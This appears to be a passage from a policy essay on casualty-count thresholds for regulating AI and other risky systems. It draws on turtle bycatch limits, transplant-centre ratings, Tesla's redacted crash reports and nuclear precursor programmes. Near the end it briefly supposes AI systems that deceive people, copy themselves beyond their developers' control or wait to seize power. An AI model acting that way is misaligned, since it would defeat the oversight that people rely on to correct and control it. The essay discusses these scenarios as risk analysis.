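| 2004–2012 | 17 (briefly 46 from 2010) | 16 | March 2006, November 2011 |
| 2012–2018 | 34 | 26 | May 2018 |
| 2018–2020 | 17 | 26 | March 2019 |
| Since September 2020 | None | 16 | – |

The first closure exposed a flaw in the rules, which normally let boats keep fishing for seven days after the fleet reached a turtle limit. A week's notice helps crews far out at sea, but catching more turtles during that week has no further consequence for them. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Regulatory Amendment to the Pacific Pelagics Fishery Management Plan* (December 2006) proposed closing the fishery as soon as a limit was reached.

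A shared limit also encourages boats to fish early and carelessly. If 20 boats share the limit, each keeps all the swordfish it catches but bears only about a twentieth of the loss from an earlier closure. Since 2020, each boat has therefore had its own limit of two leatherback and five loggerhead turtles per trip. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service, a boat that reaches either limit must stop fishing and return to port, and it faces further restrictions if it does so twice in a year. A captain close to the limit could still return early and start a new trip with a fresh count, though fuel and lost fishing time make this expensive.

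Because nobody could easily change the count, people fought over the limit. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Western Pacific Pelagic Fisheries; Revised Limits on Sea Turtle Interactions* raised the loggerhead limit to 34. Conservation groups sued, and a federal appeals court rejected part of the agency's analysis in 2017. Under the settlement that followed, the fishery closed in 2018 after 33 loggerhead interactions, one below the limit. SeafoodSource's *Hawaiian longline fishery for swordfish closed due to turtle interactions* reports that the settlement also cut the limit to 17.

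The fishery council thought this was too strict. In *Closure of Swordfish fishery underscores Sea Turtle management success* (2018), it said that boats had released 99% of the turtles alive, that only two had died in 24 years, and that the loggerhead population was growing. The figures leave out turtles that died of their injuries after release, but they help explain why the agency later decided that loggerheads didn't need an annual limit.

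For leatherbacks, the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2020) chose a limit of 16 interactions, about 25% below the 21 that the government's biological assessment had allowed for. The fleet had reached eight by 27 May 2026, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles* (2026).

A limit on one fleet can also move the harm to another. Hawaiian boats sell most of their swordfish fresh on the US mainland, where buyers can switch to imports. *Unintended Consequences* (Rausser et al., 2008) treats the 2001–2004 closure of the Hawaiian fishery as a natural experiment. It compares US consumption of fresh and frozen swordfish before and after the closure to trace how much of the catch, and the turtles caught with it, moved to other regions.

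If foreign boats replace a share *s* of the lost swordfish and catch *r* times as many turtles per tonne, a closure increases the total number of turtles caught when *s* × *r* is more than 1. For example, if they catch five times as many turtles per tonne, the total rises once they replace more than a fifth of the lost swordfish.

Foreign swordfish fleets typically catch turtles at higher rates than Hawaii's, but the estimates are uncertain because few of those boats carry observers and their catch might have grown anyway. The argument is also stronger for the later closures than for the one Rausser's team studied, because Hawaiian boats didn't switch to safer hooks and bait until 2004.

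Passengers of a suspended robotaxi company might switch to a more dangerous rival that is still below its own limit.

### Transplant centres after 2007

US transplant centres couldn't easily hide deaths either, but they could choose whom to treat. *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007), a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), set conditions that centres had to meet to take part in Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. The rule covered seven kinds of transplant, including kidney, liver and heart. Medicare is the main insurer for kidney transplants, so losing certification could close a transplant programme.

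A programme broke the outcome rules if its patient deaths or failed grafts within a year of transplant met all three of these tests, according to CMS's *Solid Transplant Programs* (2024):

- They exceeded 150% of the number expected for its mix of patients and organs over two and a half years.
- The excess was statistically significant (p < 0.05).
- There were more than three above the expected number.

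The second and third tests mainly keep small centres from failing because of bad luck. By the Poisson formula, a centre with 20 expected deaths would fail at 31, about 1.5 times the expected number, while a centre with four expected deaths would fail only at nine, or 2.25 times.

A second failure within 30 months put a centre's certification at risk. CMS rarely enforced this immediately, because most centres pleaded mitigating factors and used the delay to improve. Ng (2024), in *Do transplant centers change strategies after a poor performance?*, found that 48 of 217 kidney centres failed more than once between July 2007 and December 2012. CMS was still stricter than the national transplant network, which supervised centres before 2007 and had recommended only twice that a centre lose its certification.

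A transplant centre has an hour to decide whether to accept an available kidney for a patient, and it doesn't have to tell the patient if it declines. Until 2019, Medicare didn't count patients who died on the waiting list when it assessed centres, so a cautious surgeon could protect the centre's score by turning down a risky kidney.

In *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*, Ng (2024) used data on individual kidney offers from 2003 to 2012. Ng calculated each centre's ratio of actual to expected deaths on the day of each offer, then compared how acceptance of offers changed after 2007 at centres near the limit of 1.5 and at centres with ratios below 0.5, which were at little risk of exceeding the limit.

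Centres at the limit of 1.5 became 6.1 percentage points less likely to accept a kidney, a 22% drop relative to the average acceptance rate. The effect began well below the limit. At ratios up to about 1.2, centres mainly turned down medium-risk and high-risk transplants, but closer to the limit they became cautious about all transplants. Small centres reacted more strongly, perhaps because surgeons watched the ratio and paid little attention to the significance test that protected them.

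However, Ng found little change in deaths among transplanted patients or among everyone who had received an offer. The share of kidneys that went unused also stayed fairly steady. Most rejected kidneys probably went to patients further down the list, at centres with better scores. The main losers were therefore the patients who had been first in line, while those further down gained.

Studies of what happened after a centre failed the tests disagree:

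- Schold and colleagues, in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*, found that low-performing centres did 22.4 fewer transplants on average, while other centres did 7.8 more.
- Ng's study of failing centres compared those just above the limit with those just below it. He found no evidence that failing made centres avoid risky kidneys or choose healthier patients for their waiting lists.

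Ng's comparison is better evidence of the effect of failing, because centres far above the limit may differ from others in many ways, such as their surgeons' skill. It also fits his results on kidney offers. If centres had already become cautious as they neared the limit, crossing it might not have changed their behaviour much.

The fear may have been mistaken. *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality* (Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues, 2016) examined 229 adult kidney programmes and found that those using more high-risk kidneys weren't more likely to be singled out for review. The same 30 programmes would have been identified if these kidneys had been left out of the calculation. The researchers mostly worked for the registry that produces the scores, and they used the transplant network's criteria rather than CMS's. Even if they were right,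 surgeons who didn't trust the adjustment would still have turned kidneys down.

Critics also blamed the rule for wasted organs, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites research that attributed more than 80% of the rise in discarded kidneys between 1987 and 2015 to a broader range of donors. Surgeons' caution could explain some of the rest, but much less of the rise than critics suggested.

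CMS relaxed the rule in 2016. Results between 150% and 185% of the expected number would generally require improvements without putting certification at risk. CMS made the change partly for fear that organs would go unused. Survival had also improved nationally, and because CMS compared each programme with the national average, programmes had to keep improving to maintain the same standing.

In August 2018, CMS used the rule to cut off Medicare funding for heart transplants at Baylor St. Luke's Medical Center in Houston, after journalists had revealed an unusual number of deaths and complications. A month later, the government proposed scrapping the rule, according to The Hospitalist's *Trump administration proposes weakening rules governing organ transplant centers*.

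The repeal became final in September 2019. In the Federal Register (2019), CMS said it expected more transplants and better use of organs. When objectors asked how it would now find bad programmes, CMS replied that it would keep inspecting centres and investigating complaints, and that the public could still see each programme's results every six months. New programmes still had to meet the outcome tests for their first approval.

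Some of the pressure remains because the transplant network still reviews survival rates. In March 2026, the American Society of Nephrology wrote that some programmes may decline organs to stay in good standing with the network.

### Tesla's redacted crash reports

A company can report a crash to the regulator while leaving outsiders unable to judge it, as Tesla did. Under NHTSA's confidentiality provisions, a company can withhold the description of a crash from the public as "confidential business information" (Fortune, 2026). Until May 2026, Tesla did this for every robotaxi crash it reported. The journalist Noah Washington counted 18 Tesla reports without a public description and 697 Waymo reports with full explanations.

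In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reported the number of crashes, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could say how many were the robotaxis' fault. Tesla argued that competitors could use the crash details to assess its progress.

In May it removed the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists all the descriptions, which cover July 2025 to March 2026:

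| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving | 7 |
| The automated system touched a chain, trailer hitch, pole, kerb or parked truck | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the car into a fence or barricade | 2 |
| Other (a dog, a reversing car, a punctured tyre) | 3 |

Tesla's full crash reports list no deaths and two people with minor injuries. One was hurt when a remote operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, the other when an SUV hit a Tesla from behind. A system-in-use test would probably count both injuries, but a test that required the automated system to be at fault would count neither. The full reports were better for Tesla than many critics had expected, so secrecy may have hurt the company more than it helped. The fence crash also shows why a threshold should cover remote operators.

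The dispute over driver assistance is more serious because people have died. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports on Level 2 systems, nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. In almost all of these reports, Tesla withholds the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions.

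Electrek matched the fields that remain public, such as the city, month, time and type of car, with local news coverage. By mid-October 2026, it had linked nine fatal crashes to reports in which driver assistance was on, although the original coverage hadn't mentioned it. In two of the crashes, a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) dates these two to 6 October 2025 in Florida and 31 October in Arizona.

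These matches don't show that the system caused the deaths. Driver assistance can be on while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and a car can stop because its driver has fallen ill. Tesla's share of the reports is also a poor measure of how dangerous its system is. Many of its customers use driver assistance, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, so it learns of crashes that other manufacturers may never hear about. A threshold based on raw reports would penalise Tesla for collecting this data.

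NHTSA has the full reports and can still act on them, but the redactions stop outsiders from checking whether one software version is involved in more deaths than another, or whether officials have overlooked a pattern. Such checks can work. Electrek noticed that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next release.

Tesla's case for secrecy is weaker now that it has published its robotaxi descriptions, which presumably reveal more about its most advanced software. Other companies have published theirs for years without obvious harm.

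Regulators can also agree to secrecy. Popa reports that the Dutch authority that approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request. In the United States, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) published a letter to NHTSA in June criticising "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data. According to Electrek, NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports its crashes.

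### What could make gaming harder

Independent data are the best protection against hidden casualties. A regulator could receive crash recordings directly from the cars, or ask a trusted body to match chatbot accounts with death registers. Matching accounts would need strict privacy rules and would miss people who used false names.

But Hawaii and the transplant centres both had good counts, and the harm or the avoidance moved to places the counts didn't cover. Regulators therefore also need data on what a company refuses to do, such as the trips its robotaxis decline and the conversations its chatbot ends. Ng could test whether the transplant rule had caused deaths only because he had records of patients who were offered a kidney and didn't receive it.

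Penalties have to be larger than the gain from hiding. If the chance of being caught is *q*, and a company that is caught pays a fine and has the death added to its count, hiding doesn't pay as long as

Fine > gain × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

Hiding the fifth death in the robotaxi example is worth $61 million to the company. To deter this, the fine has to exceed $61 million if the chance of detection is 50%, $243 million if it is 20%, and about $1.2 billion if it is 5%. NHTSA's maximum of about $139 million would be enough only if the chance were above 30%, and California's maximum of $1 million for breaches of its frontier AI law only if it were above 98%. Rewards for whistleblowers may therefore achieve more than higher fines, because they make detection more likely.

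Regulators can punish concealment by taking away a company's permit, and California suspended Cruise partly for withholding information. That penalty can't deter a company from hiding the fifth death, because the company would lose its permit for certain by reporting the death and risks nothing worse by hiding it. Concealment has to carry an additional penalty, such as a long ban on applying again or criminal charges against the managers responsible.

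A regulator can also make less depend on the last death. If each death removed a fifth of the fleet, hiding any one of them would save the company about $20 million, and deterring that would take a third of the fine needed for the fifth death under the original rule. But the company would then have a much stronger reason to hide its first death. CMS made a similar change when it added a milder consequence for results between 150% and 185%.

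A presumption against whoever withholds data, like the one in China's pilot, works well once the authorities know about a casualty. It should apply to both fault and cause, except when a fire destroyed the data. It does not help with deaths that nobody has connected to the system. It also would not have affected Tesla, which gave its data to the regulator and withheld them only from the public. A rule could address withholding from the public by letting a company exclude a death from its count only if it publishes its evidence for the exclusion.

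Risk adjustment reduces the temptation to avoid difficult cases. If a chatbot company attracts many users with severe depression, its limit should reflect the higher number of suicides expected among them. Otherwise the company would have an incentive to turn them away.

Ng's model in *Risk Adjustment in Performance Scores* shows why this may not be enough. Predictions are imperfect, the errors hurt small organisations more, and a model based only on patients who received transplants may misjudge those whom centres turned away. Companies could also exaggerate how risky their users are, so someone independent has to measure the risk. Regulators don't always adjust for risk from the start. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), the agency launched a payment scheme for kidney transplants in July 2025 without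 adjusting its graft survival measure for donor and recipient risks, and left that to later rules.

Renaming and splitting are easier to prevent. A rule can tie the count to the driving software rather than the company, and keep it tied through updates, sales and licences. The four companies in the earlier example would then share one count of eight deaths a year, so the owner would gain nothing by splitting the fleet.

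It is hard to decide when software counts as new. If a company retrains its system from scratch on the same data, the new version may repeat the old mistakes or make none of them. A regulator could count the old version's deaths against the new one by default, and remove them once the company shows that the new version no longer makes those mistakes in tests that the old one fails. A small company that licenses another firm's software could also lose its permit over deaths in a city where it has never operated. That may be fair if the software caused the deaths, but not if the other firm caused them by maintaining its cars badly.

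## Rare catastrophes that a casualty count cannot catch in time

A casualty threshold doesn't cap the number of deaths. It stops a system after people have died, and more can die before the system is off. Roughly,

Total deaths = K + O + r × d

where K is the threshold, O is the overshoot (the deaths beyond K in the event that crosses it), r is the number of deaths per day after the crossing, and d is the number of days until the system stops.

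For a robotaxi fleet, the overshoot and the delay usually add few deaths. Suppose the limit is five deaths, and the fleet kills one person every two months on average and stops six days after the fifth death. The expected total is 5.1 deaths. But if the count stood at four and the next crash killed eight people in a minibus, the overshoot would be seven and the total about 12.

The delay matters much more when a system kills quickly. Suppose thousands of hospitals use the same AI system to set drug doses, and a faulty update makes it kill 200 patients a day. The death toll reaches a limit of 50 in six hours. If officials then need four days to link the deaths to the software and have it switched off, the total is 850. A limit of five would have reduced that to 805.

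A single event can exceed the casualty threshold by any amount. If it kills 10,000 people, it makes almost no difference whether the threshold was five or 50.

### Two systems and a limit of 50

Suppose two AI systems would each lose their authorisation permanently after 50 deaths. System A kills 10 people every year. System B kills a million people in one year out of 1,000 and nobody in the other years, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year.

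| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a typical year | 10 | 0 |
| Average deaths per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of still running after ten years | 0% | 99% |
| Average deaths over ten years, no limit | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average deaths over ten years, limit of 50 | 50 | 9,955 |

The limit removes A after five years, halving the deaths A causes over the decade. It reduces the deaths B causes by less than 0.5%, because it can only prevent a second catastrophe. Lowering the limit to one death would remove A within weeks, but B would still have a 99% chance of lasting the decade.

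### What a clean record can prove

A regulator would need a very long safe record to spot B. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1 in 1,000, this falls to 5% only after about 3,000 years. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*.

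Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%. For B to be no deadlier than A on average, its yearly risk would have to be at most 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take 300,000 system-years without a catastrophe.

Running many copies of a system doesn't necessarily shorten the wait. A year of use in 3,000 hospitals gives the regulator 3,000 system-years of evidence if the hospitals use separate systems that could fail independently, but only one system-year if they all use the same model and the danger is a flaw that would make every copy fail at once.

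### Heavy tails

Car crashes rarely kill more than a few people because a car has only a few seats. Other kinds of harm are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the total.

Suppose 100 AI accidents a year kill at least one person each, every tenfold increase in the death toll makes accidents ten times rarer, and no accident kills more than a million people. Then ten accidents a year kill at least 10 people each, one a year kills at least 100, and one every ten years kills at least 1,000. Accidents with 1 to 10 deaths kill about 230 people a year on average, as do accidents with 10 to 100 deaths and those in each larger tenfold band.

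Accidents that kill more than 1,000 people account for half of long-run deaths, but about 90% of years have none. A regulator who calculated the average annual death toll from a few years without one would probably get about half the true average.

### One model everywhere

Widespread use of one model can turn many moderate risks into a single catastrophic one. Suppose 1,000 hospital groups each have their own AI system, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making an error that kills 1,000 patients. On average, one group has such a disaster each year. The regulator can stop that system and warn the other 999 groups.

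If all the groups use the same model and the error occurs everywhere at once, the average is still 1,000 deaths a year, but the hospitals now have the same pattern of risk as System B. Many of Baidu's robotaxis stalled together in Wuhan, which was a mild example of this kind of failure.

A shared model does have the advantage that the developer can repair every copy at once if a small accident reveals the flaw before it causes failures everywhere.

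### Harm that continues after a shutdown

Switching off a robotaxi ends the danger from it, but if a model has helped someone make a contagious pathogen, switching off the model doesn't stop the epidemic. The formula therefore needs another term for deaths after the shutdown. The same problem arises if a model has copied itself to servers that its developer doesn't control.

Gomez and colleagues divide the reversibility of an AI incident into four questions: whether people can contain it, regain control of the system, restore the damaged technology, and return society to its earlier state. After a cyberattack on a hospital, people might manage the first three but not the fourth, because patients had died.

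Three conditions together justify their rule of escalating some incidents before anyone confirms harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may see that its model gave a user instructions for a weapon but have no way of knowing whether the user built it.

### Limits on estimated risk

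A regulator can limit how likely a system is to cause deaths instead of counting them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of killing a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, regulators commonly require companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

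Many regulators set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. The acceptable yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Under a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an event is unacceptable. System B's chance of disaster is ten times that, and its toll would be 1,000 times larger. It would exceed the limit on its first day, if someone had estimated its risk correctly.

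That condition is hard to meet because forecasters of AI catastrophes have few past incidents to learn from, so they have to rely on models and expert judgement. FAA engineers, by contrast, have records of similar parts to use when they forecast deaths from known aircraft faults. The relevant information about AI is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold intelligence about possible attackers.

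Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and splitting the question, so that one person estimates the chance that an attacker acquires a pathogen, another estimates the chance that the attacker releases it, and so on. This makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular answer, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. If five assessors each halved their estimate, the combined probability would fall to 1/32 of its proper value.

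A company could also argue that its model adds little risk because a rival already offers a similar one. If every company makes this argument, none has to hold back. A rule therefore has to specify the baseline for measuring added risk, such as a world without any of these models.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates should inform decisions but not determine them until the methods improve. Later work is mostly similarly cautious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a few defined scenarios and setting limits specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that governments can work out what they would need to respond to many possible crises, but can't accurately assess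 and compare the risks.

### Capability triggers

Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to help set capability triggers like those in AI companies' safety policies. Companies would then rely mainly on the triggers, because a model's abilities are easier to assess than its risk.

Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. It thinks 1,000 people a year would attempt one, each with a 1 in a billion chance of success without AI, which makes the total chance 1 in a million. A model that made each attempt ten times more likely to succeed would raise the total to the limit, so the trigger should be set just below a tenfold increase in the chance of success. But if 10,000 people would try, the risk is already at the limit without AI, and any increase would exceed it. The right trigger therefore depends on a guess about how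 many people would attempt an attack.

Some frameworks add an earlier warning level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one such framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The EU's code of practice requires companies to define at least one capability level that their current models haven't reached, and to estimate when they will pass it, so that authorities have time to prepare.

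These triggers would catch System B only if its catastrophe depended on an ability that someone had thought to test. A medical model could give every hospital the same wrong dose on the same day without having any dangerous new ability.

### Counting near misses

Near misses can reveal a rare danger much sooner than deaths do. Suppose System B kills a million people only if three safeguards fail in the same year, and each fails independently in one year out of ten. The chance of all three failing in a given year is 1 in 1,000, as before. But over a decade, the regulator would expect to see about three individual safeguard failures, and would have a 24% chance of seeing a year in which exactly two safeguards failed.

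The regulator could also weight each near miss by the deaths it might have caused. After one safeguard fails, the chance that the other two fail as well is 1 in 100, so a single failure counts as 10,000 expected deaths. A limit of 50 expected deaths would stop B the first time any safeguard failed, probably within a few years and before anyone had died.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked in a similar way for decades. In 1978 an expert committee recommended analysing the warning signs of reactor accidents as they appeared. The following year, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC then set up a programme to study "precursors", events or faults that make damage to a reactor's core more likely.

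NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency identifies accident precursors at nuclear plants. A contractor screens the reports that plants have to file about failures and other events, and rejects about 85% of them. Analysts enter the remaining events into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that each would lead to core damage or, for a fault, how much it increased that chance. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, with a higher cut-off for some automatic shutdowns. If it is at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC reports the event to Congress as a significant precursor.

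Suppose a nuclear plant loses its connection to the power grid once every 30 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If neither starts, there is a one in ten chance that the staff fail to restore power in time and the core is damaged. The yearly chance of core damage is then about 1 in 3 million. If one generator has been broken for three months without anyone noticing, the chance over those months is about 1 in 120,000. The fault is a precursor even if the grid never failed during that time.

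Such faults are common among real precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, six of which involved backup generator problems that had lasted three to nine months.

Near misses vary greatly in severity. Of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, 262 carried a risk above 1 in a million, 26 above 1 in 1,000 and three above 1 in 10, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. From 2015 to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would have given almost all the weight to the other 72.

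AI regulators can't copy these calculations yet. Engineers can list a reactor's pumps, valves and generators, and they have decades of data on how often these parts fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's break-in at one government website might lead to a failure of the power grid. A regulator could start with a short list of events that always count as serious, such as a developer losing control of a model, and add probabilities as it learns more.

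### Colour-coded limits

The NRC also uses fixed limits on routine measures of a plant's performance. One is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year's running. Each result has a colour, and the colour determines the minimum response:

| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Ordinary inspections |
| White | Over 3, up to 6 | An extra inspection to review the company's analysis of the causes |
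| Yellow | Over 6, up to 25 | A deeper inspection, including whether the problem extends further |
| Red | Over 25 | A broad inspection, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, and written commitments |

According to NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency set the first limit so that about 95% of plants would be green. It set the other two where, in its models, the yearly chance of core damage rises by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even a red result is meant to leave a safety margin, so that the agency can act before the public is in undue danger.

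No colour automatically closes a plant. Under rules the NRC (2026) updated in May, officials must order a shutdown if they judge a company's performance unacceptable, meaning they lack reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public. After a red result, they must consider further action, which may include a shutdown. The system therefore makes inspections nearly automatic but leaves closure to officials' judgement. Reactors rarely reach even the middle performance categories. For 2025, the agency placed five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of its five categories (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

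### Hidden and misread near misses

A company can hide a near miss more easily than a death, because a near miss leaves no body and often has no outside witness. In spring 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war" (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). If the account is right, this was one of the most serious AI near misses so far, but the press reported it months later and it would not add to a casualty count.

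Revoking an authorisation after a few near misses would encourage secrecy, as a limit on deaths does. Aviation investigators examine near misses without assigning blame, and under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious AI incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could similarly attach only mild consequences to honest reports.

Counting how often people use a safety measure can also discourage them from using it. Some in the nuclear industry warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if the shutdown counted against the plant. The NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns. An AI rule that counted every time a company took its model offline would create the same problem.

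People can also misjudge a near miss, as Boeing did with the MD-11's failed bearings. Most of the NRC's models leave out fires inside the plant, even though a fire at the Browns Ferry plant was among the three worst events in the historical figures. Analysts have to assess that danger separately.

Some dangers don't show up in routine measures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that this and other faults had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. A few years earlier, the agency had used Davis-Besse as an example of an average plant when testing its performance measures. It acknowledges that these measures will probably provide little or no warning of a few serious events.

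### Will smaller disasters come first?

A casualty threshold could still help against catastrophes if smaller accidents usually came first. In the heavy-tailed example, hundreds of smaller accidents would come before the first one to kill at least 1,000 people, and that one would have about a 90% chance of killing fewer than 10,000. A limit of 50 deaths would stop the system early. But the threshold works only if small and large accidents have the same causes. A fleet's minor collisions, for example, reveal little about whether a hacker could take over every car at once.

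The disagreement is sharpest over AI systems that might deliberately try to seize power. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* argues that flawed or foolish systems would try first and fail, and that their failures would frighten governments into cooperating. The opposite view is that a system clever enough to deceive people and judge its own chances would wait until it could succeed. In the online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, one participant sees only a narrow range of capability between systems too weak to scare anyone and systems too capable to fail. Another replies that this may be true of taking over a country, but not of killing many people or frightening the public.

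The reply is persuasive for the near future. Systems with uneven abilities already make obvious mistakes, and if many copies were acting in different places, some could act too early. The reply is less reassuring about later systems, because developers will train away the mistakes they notice, which could leave the mistakes that are harder to detect.

Even if a warning comes, people have to act on it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action. If a warning has a 50% chance of coming in time, and governments have a 50% chance of responding well to it, the chance of being saved this way is one in four. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that societies respond poorly to shocks, and that a disaster would help mainly if people had already begun preparing. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly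 rejects the hope that disasters will bring reform by themselves.

Incidents that kill no one sometimes lead to safety reforms, but not always. Three Mile Island led to the precursor programme, although nobody died in the accident. But the DC-10's cargo-door failure in 1972 led only to voluntary changes, which didn't prevent the Paris crash. The reported near miss with the Chinese vessel drew little reaction, as Biddle (2026) pointed out in the headline *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*.

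Competition could weaken the response further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between AI developers in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so fear of it gives neither a reason to let the other go first. A small disaster could even speed up the race if each developer believed its own system was safer than its rival's. In the model, a disaster has a lasting effect only if it leads governments to change what the developers stand to gain or lose, for example through liability rules.

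A casualty threshold set in advance could revoke a developer's authorisation without a new political fight. AI companies already expect such a fight. In October 2026, Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* relayed an Axios report that executives feared a major AI-driven cyberattack on banking, internet access, electricity or water. Industry insiders thought it could happen within six to 12 months, and companies were preparing for proposals such as mandatory kill switches. Such an attack might kill few people directly, so a law meant to respond to it would also need triggers based on disruption.
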